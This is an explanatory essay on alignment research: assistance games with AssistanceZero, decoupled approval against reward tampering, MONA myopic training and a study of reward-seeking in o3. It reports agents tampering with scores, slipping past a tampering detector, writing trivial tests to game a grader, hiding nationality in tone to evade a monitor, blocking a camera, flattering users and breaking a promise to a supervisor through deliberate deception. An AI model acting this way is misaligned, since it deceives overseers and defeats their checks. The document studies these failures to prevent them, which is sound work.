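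The researchers first trained the assistant with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from the total reward alone, but the assistant hardly helped. Most of its early placements were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. It still built only 7% of the house after the researchers rewarded it for its own actions alone and gave it extra encouragement to place correct blocks. They warn that rewarding an assistant only for its own actions could be dangerous, because it might stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

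Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from choosing. A neural network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs:

- a probability for each type of block at each place in the blueprint, which serves as the reward posterior;
- a probability for each action the human might take next;
- an estimate of the total reward still to come;
- a probability for each action the assistant might take.

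The program then searches through possible futures, using the second output to predict how the human will respond and the first to score the result. With a simulated human, it built 27% of the house and cut the human's building actions from 200 to 158.

The training procedure scores the network's predictions of the blueprint and of the human's actions in the same way, with a penalty based on the probability the network gave to the correct answer. The researchers can score the blueprint predictions because they know the blueprint. A bet on θ can therefore be settled during training, so de Finetti's objection to bets on unobservable quantities does not apply. The experiment shows that an agent can infer a hidden reward on a large scale, but it tested only rewards that the experimenters had set.

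Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant that only forecasts human actions. It learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions with the blueprint removed, and it takes an action itself when it is confident that the human is about to take it, much as autocomplete does for programmers. They trained a further version to imitate an expert human assistant. All three worked with the same simulated human:

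| Assistant | Human's building actions | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Forecasts human actions | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

An assistant that only does what the human was about to do misses many chances to help, whereas AssistanceZero would dig out a foundation after watching the human mark its outline, or finish a roof while the human worked on another part of the house. This comparison is good evidence for giving an agent a variable that stands for the finished result, whatever one thinks the variable refers to. It doesn't show that the agent needs beliefs about rewards, because a forecaster can predict the finished house, not just the next action, and AssistanceZero's first output can be read as that prediction. The training methods also differed in other ways, since only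 AssistanceZero practised with a simulated human and learned from planning ahead.

A reward variable also helped the researchers model people. They recorded 18 sessions by five people and tested eight models of human building on them. Two models that chose actions only to earn reward predicted people's actions very badly, with average penalties of 12.2 and 6.9. The best model that imitated the recordings had a penalty of 1.9, but when it built by itself, small errors accumulated, and it finished 41% of a house in ten minutes, whereas people finished 80%. Adding some planning towards the reward raised the penalty slightly, to 2.0, but the model then finished 75%. So the imitation model was slightly better at predicting the next action from what people had done so far, but much worse than the planning model at predicting a whole session. Anyone who judges agents by their forecasts must decide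 how far ahead those forecasts should reach.

In the study with real people, each participant built one house five times. After a practice attempt, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the expert. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the participant broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would break the rest.

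This is the behaviour to hope for from a latent-reward agent, which treats a correction as evidence. The study didn't test whether the assistant would accept being switched off. The researchers also didn't train a second assistant on human ratings for comparison, partly because it is hard to say whether a single step left is better than a step up. Their claim that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive therefore still rests on theory.

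For chatbots, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest replacing the blueprint with a written description of a task and having a second language model judge whether the conversation completed it. An assistant that fooled its user would still get a low reward if the judge detected the deception. But the judge's verdict is also a response, so an assistant trained this way would have an incentive to exploit the judge's mistakes.

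### Asking about an action the agent did not take

An agent trained on ratings may be able to interfere with them. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed a change to approval training that removes the reward for some kinds of interference.

Suppose Rob can either do a useful job, which Alice would rate 1, or tamper with the rating form so that it adds 10 to whatever she enters. She would rate tampering 0. If Alice always rates what Rob has just done, the job scores 1 and tampering scores 10, so training makes tampering more common.

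Under decoupled approval, Rob's policy makes two independent draws. Rob carries out the first action and asks Alice about the second. Training then changes only the probability of the action she rated. If Rob tampers half the time, the recorded scores are:

| Rob asks about | Score if Rob did the job | Score if Rob tampered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Tampering | 0 | 10 | 5 |

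The extra 10 appears equally often for both questions, so the job stays ahead by 1, the same as if the form had been accurate.

The general proof is short. Let π(k) be the probability that the agent asks about action k, δ(k) the human's true approval of it, and c the amount that tampering adds to the score. The usual training rule, called policy gradient, changes the policy in proportion to the score times ∇ log π(k), the direction that makes k more likely. On average this is

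E[(δ(k) + c) ∇ log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇ log π(k)] + E[c] E[∇ log π(k)]

The last term splits into a product because c depends on the action the agent took, which it drew independently of k. The second factor is Σ π(k) ∇ log π(k) = ∇ Σ π(k), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The average update is therefore the same as it would be with honest scores.

The proof holds only if tampering adds the same amount to the score whatever the agent asks about. If Rob's tampering adds 10 only to scores for questions about tampering, and he tampers with probability p, those questions score 10p on average. Questions about the job score 1, so training favours tampering only if p is above 0.1. Uesato and colleagues suspect that some protection survives in general if actions of this kind are rare enough, but they consider their assumption too strong for many real settings. For example,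 a sales pitch that made Alice think better of sales pitches would violate it.

The experiments tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world in which the distance between two movable blocks represents the agent's score. The agent's real task is to collect apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large one worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. The agent can also change its score by pushing the blocks.

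| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
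| Ordinary reinforcement learning, with scores the agent cannot change | 6% | 14.8 |

(Q-learning is another common training rule, which estimates a value for each action.)

The first agent in the table comes closest to a response-maximising agent, because it tries to increase the total of the scores it will see. Most of the improvement came from switching to myopic optimisation of approval. Agents trained that way tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to the apples, but didn't seek out the blocks. Decoupling roughly halved the remaining tampering in one case and cut it by two thirds in the other. The 6% rate matches that of an agent with nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

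The penalty for detected tampering failed even though the detector worked well at first. It flagged 98% of episodes from a tampering agent that had not trained against it. An agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

A program, not a human, gave the approval in these experiments. It had learned the task with access to the true rewards, and each result is an average of only two training runs. A real supervisor would have the harder task of rating actions without seeing what they led to. Still, the method suits the forecast reading in one respect, because someone actually gives each rating, so a forecast of it can be scored even if the agent never takes the action. Uesato and colleagues did not train a latent-reward agent for comparison. They considered it an advantage that their method doesn't need accurate uncertainty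 estimates, which were hard to get from neural networks.

### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Some schemes for getting a high score consist of several steps that each look harmless. *MONA*, whose title stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", describes a training method that Google DeepMind researchers designed to prevent agents from learning such schemes, even when the overseer couldn't recognise them. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action with the highest sum of present and expected future rewards. The myopic method trains it to

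choose a to maximise r(s, a) + A(s, a)

Here r is the immediate reward for taking action a in state s. A is the overseer's estimate, made without waiting for the outcome, of how much the action will help later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer thinks are useful. This is close to Christiano's proposal, in a form that engineers can use to train a language model.

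The researchers used a diagram to prove a theorem about the resulting incentives. Arrows in the diagram run from each quantity to the quantities it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward it is trying to maximise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state, which affects the state after that, and each of these states affects a reward the agent is trying to maximise. The agent therefore has an incentive to control every later state and reward. In myopic training, the agent tries to maximise only the immediate reward and approval. No path through a later state leads to either of these, so the agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards.

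The agent still has an incentive to control the approval of its current action, for example by misleading the overseer about that action. The theorem also covers only the incentives that training creates, so a network could still end up with other goals or come across a multi-step scheme by accident.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

In the first of three experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. A second model scored each test for validity and correctness but didn't check whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's score depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests and poor programs that passed them. Myopic training used the same scores, but the program's score didn't affect how the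 model learned to write tests.

The researchers trained ten models with each method. Ordinary training produced higher measured scores, but myopic training produced programs that did better on thorough tests held back from training. Here, "true reward" means performance on those tests, which the researchers chose because they trusted them more than the training score. Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave room for improvement, the researchers told it that it was a "bad programmer" who should write incorrect solutions. This made the set-up somewhat artificial, and the researchers believe it affected learning in subtle ways.

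In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten version. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Over five training runs, ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to convey nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion, and the monitor almost never flagged this. Changing the nationality on the applications made this model's decisions much less accurate but had no effect on the myopically trained model, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

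In the third experiment, the agent had to push one of two boxes into a hole in a small grid world, and a camera ended the game when it detected this. By first pushing the other box in front of the camera, the agent could block its view and score twice. A fully myopic agent pushed one box in as intended, while agents that looked further ahead learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate by adding random errors, the agent needed to look further ahead to do the task at all, but some settings still gave good performance without any cheating.

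A drawback of myopic training is that an overseer won't approve of a brilliant action that looks like a mistake. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder, and the researchers doubt that their method could have found it. For now they recommend better monitoring, but they expect myopic training to become useful when systems are capable enough to hide what they are doing.

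It also doesn't prevent flattery. Chatbots trained on people's ratings can become sycophantic, telling users what they probably want to hear. A flattering answer earns its high rating at once, so an agent that looks only one step ahead still has an incentive to give it. The agent has the same incentive to write a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. The researchers advise making each step small enough for the overseer to judge properly, and using other methods to improve the overseer's judgement. Rob's misleading pitch would count as a single step if Alice rated it as soon as she heard it.

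### Approval that depends on outcomes

Cheating can return if the overseer's approval depends on results. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers gave each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the model, let the copy decide on the loan, and used the outcome as the approval for the rewriting. Training was still myopic, but the model again learned to reveal the applicant's nationality through its tone. The copy responded to the tone and made the decision that scored well.

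*MONA* ranks several ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, overseers consider how they would finish the task themselves and whether the action would help. In a less restrictive one, which the researchers expect to be right in many cases, overseers predict how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next. Approval based on the final reward depends most on outcomes and amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

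A prediction market lies between these extremes. Traders might notice that a rewritten application hints at nationality and correctly predict that it will lead to a high score. The overseer would then approve of the application without knowing why.

This is a problem for designers who want to replace values with forecasts of responses, because a more accurate forecast can make the agent less safe. If they define approval as the predicted final rating, improving the prediction brings the agent closer to maximising that rating by any means available. To keep the protection, they have to forecast instead what the overseer thinks of an action before the agent takes it. That forecast may predict outcomes less well, and the protection partly depends on this.

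In practice, a learned substitute would have to supply most of the overseer's ratings. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested a version of this in the blocked-camera world. One classifier estimated the probability that an action was part of the intended behaviour, and another the probability that it was part of the cheating. Approval was the first probability minus the second. The best agent trained this way never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. In the original researchers' released data, an agent with exact approval did so 99.9% of the time, while an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated 91.5% of the time.

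Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has few opportunities to cheat, so the absence of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The classifiers also learned from labelled behaviour, not from human ratings.

### Whose approval a trained model pursues

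A model that tries to please its grader behaves identically to one that tries to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. More observations of the same kind can't distinguish them, just as more coffees couldn't reveal the sign of β. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader.

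They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one way of writing code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Neither set described how AI models behave, so the copies had nothing to imitate. If G is the grader, D the rival authority and R the rate at which a copy uses style f, the measure is

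Δ = logit R(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − logit R(G prefers not-f, D prefers f)

where logit is the logarithm of the odds. A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. In terms of the choice model, Δ is how far the change of beliefs shifts the model's apparent preference.

The researchers kept the grader's preference out of the prompt because a model might otherwise have recognised a test and given the answer it thought the testers wanted. They included more than one authority because, in early trials with only one, models drew conclusions about what the others wanted. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain style and inferred that the leadership must want it too.

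To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to be sycophantic, one towards the grader, one towards users and one towards OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right authority. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. This may be because the training did not fully overcome the original model's lean towards the grader.

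They then applied the method to four stages of a training run, without safety training, for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The model's tendency to side with the grader over each of three rivals (the users, the leadership and an invented European law) rose from the earliest stage to the latest, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks. The balance among the three rivals changed much less.

The most worrying results concern honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it couldn't finish the job without the tool. These are the shares of attempts in which it broke the promise:

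| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The pattern was similar in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify a report. In one transcript the researchers selected, the late model reasoned that the tests would fail if it kept its word, called its plan "explicit deception" and carried it out.

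The evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. But there are signs of similar behaviour in other models. Højmark and colleagues found that training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to cheat on coding tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points on one set of tasks. They also cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

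A latent-reward agent whose standard was the leadership's wishes would have kept the promise when the leadership wanted honesty, whatever the grader rewarded. The late model mostly didn't keep it, so training on a grader's scores had not produced such an agent. The model could have learned both parties' preferences from the documents, so the failure was not one of forecasting. Training had made it favour the grader's preferences when the two conflicted.

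It is harder to say whether the late model resembles an approval-directed agent or a response-maximising one, because both would break the promise. An approval-directed agent with this grader as its overseer would do so because the grader would rate that action highest, while a response-maximising agent would do so to collect the reward. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both motives as reward-seeking, along with the motive of a model that pleases its grader now to protect some other goal. To tell the first two apart, researchers would have to offer a model an action that the grader would rate poorly today but that would raise the model's ratings later.
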